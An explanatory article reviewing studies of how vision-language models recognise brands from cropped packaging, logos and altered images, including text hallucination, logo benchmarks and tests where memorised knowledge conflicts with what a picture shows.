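The models handled the bag of Tide PODS differently. GPT and Gemini completed the full name from "Tid" and "DS". Llama gave "Tide" but missed "PODS", and it described the brand name as printed "in large white letters". This is text hallucination, because the "e" in "Tide" was outside the frame. Molmo named no brand but described a "bullseye-like circle", which sounds like the Tide logo, so it may have failed to link a brand symbol to its brand, as it did with the bee.

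Models don't always turn an unclear name into a familiar one. GPT gave the brand of a rotated carton of Dawn orange juice as "Dalin", Gemini as "Dairymen", Llama as "Dair" and Molmo as "Dewon". All four answers begin with the right letter, which suggests that the models misread the script on the carton. "Dawn" is an ordinary English word, so they could plausibly have completed the name, but perhaps they had rarely seen it on orange juice.

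Another photograph shows a packet of McCormick "Great Guacamole" seasoning with the variety name partly out of frame. All four models named McCormick, but GPT and Llama called the mix "Great Sample" and Gemini called it "Great American Potato". Molmo's answer, "Great (partially visible)", was the most accurate, but the graders marked all four wrong.

Molmo also broke the rules by saying so, because the prompt told the models not to mention blur or that an object was only partly visible. A model that followed the prompt could leave out the missing word or invent one, but it couldn't explain why the word was missing. GPT broke the same rule when it wrote that the brand on the turned tin of Manwich sauce was "not fully visible". Other captions might have contained similar warnings if the prompt had allowed them. The scores for misframed photographs therefore combine invented names with omissions,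 and the instruction probably made invented names more common.

### When completion is a mistake

Completing a name is a mistake when the user wants a transcription. Under the rule in *Seeing is Believing?*, a model should copy clear letters, include a partly hidden letter if a person could still recognise it, and leave a space for a completely hidden letter. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a fully covered "ti", so the correct transcription is "Beau", a gap and then "ful".

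By this rule, a transcription of the detergent bag should contain only "Tid". The researchers used the rule to train a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on their test of answers free of invented text. A model can evidently learn to leave out text it can't read, but the test covered identity cards, receipts and similar documents, which rarely have a brand to recognise.

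Printed text makes it easier to measure how often models fill in or correct words on their own. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, researchers scrambled the inner letters of some words in English documents and asked models to transcribe the pages. Restoring the original spelling accounted for 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled words, under 2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's.

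Gemini 2.5 Flash is the model that completed both "Tide" and "Mucinex" in Garg and colleagues' study. Its low rate of restoring scrambled words in documents suggests that a model can complete a brand name in a caption without a general habit of correcting text. The model was asked for the brand in one task and the text in the other. The scrambled words were also fully visible, while the names on the packages were not.

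Word length seems to matter too. The same researchers highlighted single words and asked the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. If packaging works the same way, short names such as Tide, Pepsi and Sprite would be the most likely to be silently corrected. When the researchers replaced a word's letters at random, the model never restored the original, which fits the idea that it can complete a word only when some of the letters are right.

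An earlier task, *VCR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a cropped package. It covered captions inside images so that only thin strips of the letters remained. A model had to restore the words from those strips, the picture and the surrounding text, and the researchers could adjust how much of the letters to expose. A brand test could likewise uncover a name gradually and record when the model first gives it. Running the test once with the package visible and once with only the strips would show how much the design helps.

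### When the name is missing

When the frame cuts off the whole brand name, the models have to identify the brand from other cues. Every model named a rival brand for the Sprite Zero twelve-pack, even though the word "zero" was still visible. Garg and colleagues point out that Sprite almost certainly appears often in the models' training data, so unfamiliarity with the brand is unlikely to explain the errors. Molmo answered Pepsi and described the white text on the package as displaying the brand name, which was not in the picture.

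A misframed box of Kellogg's Corn Pops produced a wider range of answers. Gemini named Cap'n Crunch's Crunch Berries, Llama named Kraft macaroni and cheese, and Molmo named Coffee-Mate creamer. GPT described a cereal, "likely corn flakes", and gave no brand. All four captions mention yellow, so the models had picked up the main colour of the box. But many supermarket products have yellow packaging, and none of the models identified the brand from the rest of the visible design. Sighted people can recognise the product in this photograph.

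Several captions misidentify the product and quote lettering that matches the mistake. A blurred photograph of Yoplait yogurt shows a pink lid with a white ribbon. Gemini called it a chocolate and reported the word "GODIVA" in white, and Llama reported "Dr Pepper" in white next to a stylised "D". Gemini described a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans as Dole strawberries and supplied wording for the Dole label. A caption that quotes a brand name therefore doesn't show that the model read it. The model may have chosen a brand first and then described the lettering that such a package would have.

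Legible text can also lead to the wrong brand. For example, Molmo suggested Horizon Organic for the O Organics almond milk, although the two companies' cartons look completely different. Gemini read "ORGANICS" below an orange and blue logo on the same carton but did not give it as the brand, while GPT identified the brand correctly.

Models can misread even large, clear print. One package of ground beef is labelled 90% lean and 10% fat in its upper left corner. GPT and Molmo gave 93% lean and Gemini gave 96%, both believable figures for ground beef. Llama's caption gave no figure.

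### Text panels and the odds of a correct caption

The individual examples suggest that visible text often matters, and the regression can help check whether this holds across the whole collection. Garg and colleagues pooled all 7,436 captions and estimated how the odds of a correct caption changed when the photograph showed a text panel, a large block of print such as a nutrition label.

In well-framed photographs without other flaws, a text panel cut the odds by 43.5%. In misframed ones the effect went the other way. The coefficient for a text panel is −0.5707, and an additional term, called an interaction, adds 0.8561 if the photograph is also misframed. The two multipliers are:

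- well framed: e^(−0.5707) ≈ 0.565
- misframed: e^(−0.5707 + 0.8561) = e^(0.2854) ≈ 1.33

A panel thus raises the odds by about a third in misframed photographs. Both figures compare photographs with the same framing, with and without a panel. If a model were right on half of the misframed photographs without a panel (odds of 1 to 1), a panel would raise its accuracy to about 57%. If a model were right on 95% of the well-framed photographs without a panel, a panel would lower its accuracy to between 91% and 92%.

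Bad framing still cut the odds by more than 60% in photographs with a panel, compared with about 84% in photographs without one.

Garg and colleagues suggest that when the logo is out of view, a panel can still supply clues, such as the long description on a frozen meal. This is plausible and fits the idea that models fall back on text when other evidence is missing. For well-framed photographs, the researchers suspect that the models give too much weight to the print and miss other details.

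Both effects have simpler explanations. Nutrition labels are usually on the back or side of a package, so a well-framed photograph of one may not include the front at all. The lower odds could then come from the missing logo rather than the extra text. In misframed photographs, the way the researchers selected pictures may explain the effect. They removed products that they couldn't identify, so a badly framed picture of a text panel probably stayed in the set only if its print was informative.

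The effect in well-framed photographs is also based on few examples. Only 39 of the 729 clean photographs contain a text panel. Across the four models combined, 88% of the captions for those photographs were correct, compared with 92% for the other clean ones. The difference is roughly seven extra wrong captions out of 156. Molmo accounted for much of it, while GPT's accuracy hardly differed between the two groups.

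The regression treats the four captions of one photograph as separate observations, although a photograph that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the others. This tends to make results look more certain than they are. The reported significance of the interaction applies to the difference between well-framed and misframed photographs. It does not test whether a panel helps in misframed photographs, which matters most for reliance on text.

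The increase of a third, if real, is for complete captions, not brand names. An ingredients list might show that a frozen meal contains chicken but not who made it, which could correct a caption that had the right brand but the wrong variety. The researchers would need to score the three parts of each caption separately to find out whether the print helped with the brand. They could do this with the published captions, because their annotations already divide the answer into these parts.

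A more basic limit is that the researchers' first filter kept only photographs in which crowdworkers had noted text. The regression therefore compares packages that show a large block of print with packages that show other words, and the Cheerios pair likewise compares more text with less. Testing how often these models could name a brand from its colours, shape or mascot alone would require pictures that contain no words.

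## Brands shown without their names

Many companies use a symbol without their name, so logos are an easy source of pictures that contain no words. Li and colleagues took their logos from LogoDet-3K, a public collection of logo images, and tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and the older open model LLaVA-1.6 13B. A model succeeded on a pure symbol, such as the Nike swoosh, if it produced no text, and on a pure-text logo if it copied the visible wording exactly.

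| Logos | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | LLaVA-1.6 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure symbol (no text invented) | 47.3% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 33.9% |
| Hybrid | 96.6% | 97.0% | 95.4% | 80.1% |
| Pure text (exact wording) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All four models copied text logos almost perfectly and invented text for more than half of the symbols.

The scores for hybrid logos are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues define success as producing no spurious text "when none is visible", but hybrid logos always contain text. They presumably accepted answers that added nothing to the printed words. Those words usually include the brand's name, so a model could recognise the symbol, write the name without reading it and still be marked correct.

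The pure-text scores have a similar weakness, because a model may know wordmarks such as Google and Coca-Cola by sight.

### Right brand, wrong transcription

As with the can at an angle, whether a brand name is an error depends on the question. The Nike swoosh contains no letters, so three possible answers would count as follows:

| Answer | "What words are visible?" | "Which brand is this?" |
|---|---|---|
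| "Nike" | Wrong (text hallucination) | Correct |
| "Puma" | Wrong (text hallucination) | Wrong |
| "None" or "I can't tell" | Correct | Abstention |

Li and colleagues' score penalises a correct brand name as much as a wrong one, and they do not report how many of the names that models produced were correct. The 53% of symbols for which o3 produced text could therefore include many that it recognised. A model that recognised every logo and always gave its name would score 0% on this test, while a model that recognised none could score 100% by reporting no text. LLaVA's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is worse than o3 at recognising symbols.

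The wording of some answers is better evidence of a real error. Models shown the golden arches of McDonald's without any lettering answered "McDonald's" and often claimed that the text was visible, which goes beyond answering a slightly different question. The example is imperfect because the arches form an "M".

Li and colleagues report that the strict instruction to extract only readable text did not help, and neither did restricting the output to words found by a text-recognition program. The second result is odd, because a working restriction would have prevented the model from writing any other name. Perhaps the program detected letters in some symbols, or the restriction was loose. The researchers give no figures for either remedy. They conclude that the cause lies deeper than the prompt, and they trace part of it to LLaVA's visual projector.

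A tester could learn more from the same logos by asking, in separate conversations, which brand each symbol represents and what words appear in the image. A model that answers "Nike" to the first question and "none" to the second can recognise the brand without claiming to read its name. If it answers "Nike" to both, it recognises the brand but wrongly reports the name as text. If it can't name the brand and reports no words, it probably never learned the symbol.

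### Colour, outline and ornate lettering

Li and colleagues also grouped the symbols by colour and outline. Colour hardly affected how often the models invented text. o3 invented no text for 48% of black-and-white symbols and 50% of yellow ones, and LLaVA's rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points across the six colour groups.

Red logos as a group cause about as much invented text as blue ones, but the two groups contain different companies, so this comparison can't show whether colour helps a model recognise a particular brand. To find out whether a model uses Coca-Cola's red, a tester would have to recolour Coca-Cola's own packaging.

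Outline had a slightly larger effect. All four models did worst on circular symbols, with o3 scoring 45% on circles and 49% on irregular shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that a circle prompts the models to name a famous brand because many of these, especially carmakers, use round badges. The evidence is thin, since they tested only 50 to 200 logos in each condition, and even with 200 per shape a four-point gap could easily be chance. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few unusual circular logos could have affected all of them.

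Scores on a further set, Hard-60, ranged from 87% for Qwen to 98% for Gemini. It is unclear whether they show what models do when lettering is very hard to read, because the researchers describe the set in two ways. In the main text they describe it as mostly cursive and decorative lettering that even people struggle with, and in the appendix as symbols in which at least one model had repeatedly reported text. The printed examples include both the Hot Wheels lettering and an omega that, according to the annotator, contains no actual letters.

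The first description fits the scores better. Models that invent text for half of ordinary symbols would be unlikely to avoid doing so on nearly all of a set chosen because it causes that mistake. But if the logos contain ornate text, a model could answer correctly by reading the text or by recognising the style of its lettering, and the score doesn't show which it did.

### Nine distortions

Li and colleagues then distorted the logos in nine ways. They blurred them, sharpened them, inverted their colours, flipped them horizontally or vertically, rotated them by 90 degrees, 180 degrees or a random angle, and covered parts of them with black rectangles.

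| Model | Range over the eight other distortions | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.7% to 98.2% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% to 99.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96.9% to 97.4% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 91.0% to 91.3% | 50.6% |

The heading of the original table lists both accuracy on text logos and avoidance of invented text on symbols, but each cell holds one number. That number must come mainly from text logos, because a model that invents text for half of all symbols could not average 98% on a mixture with many symbols in it.

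The software placed the rectangles at random, so they could cover letters, a symbol or blank background, and the scores are not broken down by what the rectangles hid. The last column therefore doesn't prove that the models depend on the letters. Li and colleagues suggest that occlusion does so much damage because it removes the most informative parts, such as iconic shapes. Their data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the rectangles hid letters the models needed to copy.

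The scoring also matters. If the correct answer for a covered logo was still the full name, a model got the point for completing the name from memory but not for accurately copying the letters still visible. The 51% to 59% would then combine logos whose letters the rectangles failed to cover with logos whose names the models completed. The test would partly measure how well models complete names, and a model that transcribed more accurately could score lower.

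It is also unclear how much of each logo was covered. In the main text, each of up to three rectangles covers at most 30% of the logo's area, so together they could cover up to 90%. In the appendix, each rectangle is at most 30% of the logo's height and 30% of its width, or 9% of its area, so three cover at most 27%. A 40-point drop in accuracy would be unsurprising with 90% of the logo covered but rather striking with 27% covered.

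The high scores under the other distortions also call for caution. A blur filter seven pixels wide can ruin a small logo but barely change a large one. Flipping or rotating a logo leaves every letter in the picture, so a model doesn't have to rely on anything else. The scores are also remarkably uniform. LLaVA fell from 99.5% to about 91% whether the researchers sharpened a logo or turned it upside down, although upside-down text is usually much harder to read. Molmo did far worse on rotated packages in Garg and colleagues' product photographs.

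Perhaps the models recognised many of these wordmarks as pictures, which would make the angle less important. The figures may also be misleading. With 200 logos, a score can change only in steps of half a point, so LLaVA's scores of 91.0%, 91.1%, 91.2% and 91.3% can't all come from single runs on samples of that size. The researchers may have averaged several samples or used more logos than they state.

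Two smaller inconsistencies affect anyone reusing the results. The random rotation covers the full circle in the main text but only 45 degrees either way in the appendix. Also, o3's "total" of 97.95% is almost exactly the average of its eight scores without occlusion, while the average of all nine is 93.7%. The other models' totals follow the same pattern, so quoting them would leave out the effect of occlusion, the only distortion that seriously lowered scores.

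### A car without its badge

A logo by itself leaves out most of what makes a product familiar. The closest test of trade dress, meaning a product's overall look, is an experiment by Malarz and colleagues in which Qwen still picked the right brand for all 99 BMWs shown without their badges. Given that result, Qwen's true failure rate on similar pictures is probably below about 3%.

The pictures were probably easy to identify. The model had also identified all 99 cars with their badges on, but in the researchers' wider benchmark it chose BMW for only 56% to 61% of the pictures that three recent image generators made from BMW prompts. Many of those prompts referred to the brand only indirectly, with phrases like "German car", so some of the pictures may not have looked like BMWs, whereas the 99 evidently did. The benchmark's prompts also included instructions to highlight three features of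 each product. If the 99 pictures came from similar prompts, the grille may be more prominent in them than in a street photograph.

The test also lacks a simple control. A model that answered "BMW" to every car without a badge would have scored 99 out of 99 too. Qwen probably doesn't do this, but the score alone can't rule it out. Asking the same question about Audis and Mercedes, the other cars on the list, with their badges erased would show whether it does.

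Malarz and colleagues wanted a model that could replace people in judging whether a picture still shows a brand, so they compared ten models with human labels. The test set contained the 1,200 unbranded pictures from their guessing test and 1,200 branded ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking matched the labels 90.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model reasoning before it answers, but Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which is half the size and answers directly, also reached 90.8% with the same prompt. The smaller model named a brand in slightly fewer of the unbranded pictures, 19.4% compared with 21.3%.

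These figures can't all describe the same 2,400 pictures. Naming a brand in 21.3% of the unbranded pictures would produce about 255 mistakes, but an accuracy of 90.8% allows only 221 in the whole set. The mismatch is larger for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which named a brand in 47% of the unbranded pictures but has a reported accuracy of 86%. Malarz and colleagues may have calculated accuracy on a different selection of pictures. Until that is clear, the rate of false brand names is the safer guide to how far to trust the judge.

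For comparison, conventional object detectors were trained on 4,800 pictures in which annotators had drawn boxes around logos, lettering and trade dress. The detectors named a brand in only 14% of the unbranded pictures, but their overall accuracy was 54%. They found explicit logos well but were poor at recognising a general design in a new setting.

The annotators had marked 3,370 pieces of trade dress and only 1,303 pieces of lettering, so these pictures contain many brand cues that a model can use without reading. Supermarket cartons often have fewer. For example, four models gave four different answers for the yellow Corn Pops box in Garg and colleagues' collection when its name was out of the frame. None of these studies hides only the brand text on real packages and then measures how often a model still names the brand, so the BMW result has no direct equivalent for groceries.

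### Matching a symbol without knowing its name

A model can fail to name a symbol because it can't make out the design or because it never learned whose design it is. Molmo described the Cheerios bee without naming the right cereal, which looks like the second kind of failure. *Logo-VGR* (Liang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that largely removes the need to know whose design a logo is. The model sees pictures of a product with three candidate logos and their brand names, and picks the matching brand or "none of the above".

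The researchers, from Nankai University and ByteDance, designed the task for checking products on shopping platforms, where no model could memorise every brand. They trained small models on 373 common brands and tested them on common brands and on 109 rarer ones missing from the training set.

| Model | Extra training | Common brands | Rarer brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 55.4% | 67.1% |
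| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correct answers only | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Logo-VGR | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 67.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct answers only | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 67.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 67.9% | 90.5% |

Training on correct answers raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 25 points on the brands used in training and by only 3 on other brands. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15 points on the training brands and lost 3 on the others. Both models seem to have learned those particular brands more than the skill of comparing logos.

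The larger models without extra training did better on rarer brands than on common ones. GPT-4.1 was right about 68% of the time for common brands and 90% for rarer ones. Liang and colleagues attribute this to less popular brands having fewer versions of their logos and attracting fewer counterfeits. For example, it is difficult for a model to decide whether a slightly altered swoosh on a fake Nike shoe matches the real logo. This explanation is plausible, but the wrong candidates offered for the rarer brands may also have been easier to reject.

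"Rarer" here means absent from the extra training, but many of these brands may still have appeared in GPT-4.1's training data. Some of the logos also contain words that a model could match by reading, such as the Alexander Wang wordmark, one of the printed examples, so the scores do not measure recognition alone. They suggest that a good model can often identify which of several designs it is shown, even when the brand is obscure.

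Logo-VGR improved the small models by rewarding them for sound reasoning and for giving the logo's coordinates. Those coordinates can evidently be wrong almost every time even when most of a model's answers are right. In an intermediate experiment that rewarded coordinates merely for being in the right format, fewer than 1% of the boxes matched a real logo. Versions trained with that reward still chose the right brand in 82% to 86% of questions about the rarer brands. Rewarding accurate boxes raised the share that matched to 62% and the brand score to 88%.

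### Famous and obscure brands

Without candidate names to choose from, a model has to supply the name itself, so a brand's fame should matter much more. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 3,500 questions in nine categories, from birds to stadiums. About 260 of the questions are in the category for brands, logos and graphic design.

The researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI rejected images with labels, watermarks or other text that revealed the answer. They also removed close copies of pictures in two large web collections, so that a model was less likely to have memorised the exact image. A person who did not know the answer then tried each question, and the researchers reviewed any disagreement. One of the remaining questions requires the name of a trademark, and the answer is EgyptAir.

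The score for each category combines two rates:

F = 2AC / (A + C)

where A is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and C is the share it gets right among those it attempts. Over the whole test, GPT-5.1 had an A of 24.5% and declined to answer 16.3% of the questions, which gives a C of 29.3% and an F of 26.7%. A model that never declines has the same value for all three.

| Model | Brands (F) | All categories except people (F) |
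|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.4 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.3 | 23.5 |

With about 260 questions, each brand score has a margin of about five or six points either way, so the top two are tied. Zhou and colleagues also used both in building the test. Kimi, Moonshot's own family of models, suggested some of the subjects, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each image supported its answer. This may have tilted the questions slightly in those models' favour.

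In the logo experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B produced text for 56% of Li and colleagues' pure symbols. It scored only 22 on these brand questions, though it never declined to answer. The two tests use different images, but a model that readily produces names may still be poor at identifying brands.

The best models may recognise more than half of the logos a person is likely to meet, because the scores come from a test with many easy questions removed. Zhou and colleagues gave the candidate questions to five leading models, discarded every question that all five answered correctly, and then thinned out the remaining easy ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that all five models recognised the same 600 of 1,000 logos. A model that recognised those 600 and half of the other 400 would score 50% on the published test, despite recognising 800 of the 1,000.

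The category also covers more than naming brands. One question shows an advertisement and asks for its medium, and the answer is "direct-mail advertisement". Some product recognition questions are in other categories, such as one in the objects category that requires the exact name "iPhone 17 Pro". The brand score is therefore an approximate measure of how well models name brands.

To study the effect of fame, Zhou and colleagues looked up how common each answer was in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of captioned web images. The questions that most models answered correctly were concentrated among the most common names, and harder questions tended to have rarer answers. This pattern held broadly across the categories, although brands were more common than most. The researchers had people review the hardest questions to make sure that rarity, rather than poor images, made them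 difficult.

This is good evidence that models recognise famous things better, but fame is harder to measure for brands. When counting names, it is hard to separate Apple the company from apples, or Puma from the animal, so a brand named with an ordinary word may seem more famous than its logo is. Counting pictures of the logo would be a better measure but would take much more work.

Fame can also raise a model's score on a brand it doesn't recognise. A model that guesses "Pepsi" for every blue box of soft drinks will score very well on Pepsi, and the habit will show only in its mistakes on other drinks, such as Sprite Zero. A test of brand fame should therefore count how often a model gives each name incorrectly as well as correctly.

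The models' stated confidence does little to identify such guesses. Zhou and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error of the five models, at 38 points, and Qwen3-VL-235B had an error of 69. Gemini 3 Pro gave confidence scores of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, but got fewer than half of the questions right. These figures cover all subjects, and the models' confidence may be more reliable for famous brands.

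Scores have risen since those first results. In July, Kimi (2026) published figures for WorldVQA ForceAnswer, a version of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. There is no separate score for brands.

As its name suggests, this version seems to make models answer every question, which could raise scores by turning refusals into lucky guesses. That can't explain the whole improvement if the questions are the same. GPT-5.2 originally answered 28.0% correctly and declined 5.4%, so even if every forced guess had been right, it would have scored 33.4%, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.8%.

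### Knowing a brand and failing to recall it

A model that misidentifies a subject may still know facts about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer, asking for facts about landmarks, people and other subjects that appeared only in a picture. On average, 76% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 85% of those questions correctly.

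The models had thus learned the facts but had not identified what the images showed. To find out what would help, Min and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it must have had the necessary knowledge. They stopped a failed attempt just before the model proposed its first wrong name, inserted a sentence into its reasoning and let the model continue.

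In some runs the sentence described a distinctive detail, like the keys beside a seated man in a painting, which identify him as Saint Peter. This raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing. A further general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. When the researchers inserted the sentence after the model had proposed the wrong name, the detail still added 7.2 points and the general description did not help.

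Min and colleagues' experiment did not single out brands, but its distinction between general and specific descriptions fits the packaging examples. "A yellow box of cereal" could describe many products, while a bee with a honey dipper points to one. If the results for landmarks and paintings also hold for brands, some models that fail to recognise a brand may have learned its mascot or bottle shape but not be using that information.

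GPT-6.1 Sol was given the correct answer when it proposed the details, and the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the subject without seeing the picture. The result therefore shows that the models could connect a detail described in the inserted sentence with a name, but it doesn't show that they could have found the detail themselves.

Min and colleagues then trained two small models to look for such details, rewarding them for mentioning the details as well as for answering correctly. On WorldVQA, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 17.5% to 19.0% and Qwen3.5-9B from 20.5% to 22.3%. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the scores to 18.3% and 21.1%. The small gains suggest that on WorldVQA, which is full of rare subjects, these models more often lacked the knowledge than overlooked the details.

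## When the printed text, the object and the model's memory disagree

A conflict test, such as printing "Pepsi" on a Coca-Cola can, shows which cue a model follows but not how well it could do with either one alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can name 95% of a set of products from the text alone and 90% from the design alone. It might still follow the text every time the two disagree, and a tester who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the design hardly matters. The result also depends on how strong each cue is in the picture. The model might follow the word "Pepsi" in large print but not on a small sticker.

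It is also unclear which brand a model should give when a can has the wrong name on it. The best answer is probably "a Coca-Cola can with 'Pepsi' printed on it", but a test with only two options doesn't allow that answer.

### A fourth stripe on the shoe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what the models have memorised about familiar things. They used image generators to alter well-known logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three on an Adidas shoe, and checked the results by hand. The logos came from two shoe brands and three car brands and were shown on shoes or vehicles. The models had to count the altered part, such as the white stripes on the left Adidas shoe.

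All five models were from 2025. They identified every unaltered subject and always gave the right count for it. On the altered logos, they gave the right count 6% of the time and the remembered count 93% of the time.

| Model | Altered shoe logos | Altered car logos | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.4% | 1.1% | 13.9% |
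| o3 | 21.0% | 1.1% | 18.5% |
| o4-mini | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.3% |

The 17.05% average covers logos, animals, flags, chess pieces, game boards, patterned grids and optical illusions, so it isn't a score for logos alone. The models scored 51% on the yes-or-no questions about illusions, about what guessing would get. Without those questions, the average is 11.4%.

The differences between models on shoes may not be reliable, because a few pictures could change the ranking. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 23 different shoe pictures, each shown at three sizes with two wordings of the question. Random variation between answers probably doesn't explain the low scores, because average accuracy varied by less than a percentage point when the researchers ran two of the models five times. GPT-5, which they tested later, gave the right count for 15% of the logos.

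### Memory or poor eyesight?

A model that answers "three" may be repeating what it learned about Adidas, or it may have failed to detect the extra stripe. Vo and colleagues ran several more tests to find out which.

In one test, the researchers extended each picture upwards and printed the subject's name in the new space, leaving the rest untouched. Writing "Adidas" above the shoe added a second cue for the remembered answer. Accuracy over the seven topics fell by a further 2.7 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. This fits the memory explanation, but the researchers don't report a version with an unrelated word in the same place, so some of the drop might come from adding any text.

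Removing the background had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 76% to 35%. The rest of the shoe or car evidently helps to prompt the remembered answer. But correct answers replaced only about half of the remembered answers that were lost. Other wrong counts rose from 7% to 27% of all answers, so the models often miscounted even when they no longer gave the remembered answer.

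Poor vision probably explains part of the result for logos. Vo and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on cars because the badges are so small. They also tested Molmo 72B, which was trained to point at objects before counting them. When it pointed first, it counted the legs of altered animals correctly 90% of the time, but the altered parts of logos only 9% of the time. If memory were the only obstacle, pointing should have helped with both.

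Results from o4-mini also suggest that size matters. A version with tools to crop and enlarge pictures used them for only 11% of the logo questions, but it answered 69% of those correctly. That is only about 15 answers, and the model may have enlarged the pictures in which it had already detected something odd.

The researchers also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to see where the information was lost. A simple classifier using only the image encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, while the complete model scored 50%, no better than chance. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but this didn't affect the model's answers. The complete model was also bad at counting in general. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, even though it had no remembered answer to mislead it.

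### The same test on newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. In about three-quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the remembered count.

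The set includes 31 pairs of logos, such as a Starbucks logo with a second crown, but these averages cover 17 categories, not just logos. The averages look much better than the 17% in the earlier study. Some of the improvement may come from bolder edits, since a giraffe with five heads is easier to see than an extra stripe.

The models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the remembered count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part missing, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with one added. If this holds for packaging, a model would be more likely to overlook a missing part of a logo than an added one.

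To test whether the question's wording caused the errors, the researchers replaced specific names with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal". This made almost no difference, so the models must have identified the subjects from the pictures. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. These effects are all small compared with the 42-point gap.

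### Blue strawberries

A model's answer can follow the picture even when the picture contradicts the model's memory. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a set of realistic pictures in which familiar things have the wrong colour or size, such as a blue strawberry. They tracked the models' predictions through successive layers, the processing steps between the input and the answer. The early predictions reflected the remembered colour, but in the middle and later layers they shifted towards the colour in the picture, which usually determined the final answer. The researchers could also steer a model towards either answer by changing its internal activity.

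The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Blue covers the whole strawberry, so a model can detect it without finding any particular part. A fourth stripe takes up little of the picture, and the model has to separate it from three similar stripes. Models seem to give the remembered answer mainly when the contrary evidence is small or hard to extract.

For brands, this suggests that a model would probably describe a blue Coca-Cola can as blue, but would be more likely to miss a slightly altered logo on it. This does not establish whether the model would still call the can Coca-Cola, because describing a colour and using it to identify a brand are different tasks.

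### Misprinted words

When a word is misprinted, the spelling a model has learned conflicts with the letters on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a paper by researchers at Amazon, tested words with similar-looking or random letters, as well as the words with shuffled letters described earlier, across 1,706 documents.

The table compares Qwen3-VL-235B with Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program, on the research papers in the collection. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the page's words that a system reproduced with the share of its output words that were right.

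| Alteration | "standard" becomes | Change in Qwen's F1 | Change in Tesseract's F1 | Qwen's errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking letters | stsnbard | −12.4 | −0.2 | 80% |
| Shuffled inner letters | sdanartd | −6.5 | +0.4 | 69% |
| Random letters | xkpmewqi | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0.7% |

Qwen read the unaltered papers more accurately than Tesseract, with an F1 of 93 against 89. Its losses on the altered papers were large, given that the researchers had changed only about one word in eight. A fall of 6.5 points suggests that Qwen got very roughly half of the shuffled words wrong.

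Qwen lost the least on the random letters, although they should be the hardest to transcribe because no part of the word is predictable. It could evidently copy unfamiliar strings quite well. It failed more often when the letters resembled a familiar word, and then it usually wrote that word.

The 80% figure for similar-looking letters may include some accidental corrections, because a system that mistakes an "s" for an "a" can restore the original word without any knowledge of spelling. About 15% of Tesseract's errors in this condition matched the original word, but none did when the letters were shuffled. The shuffled words are therefore the cleaner test of whether a model corrects what it reads.

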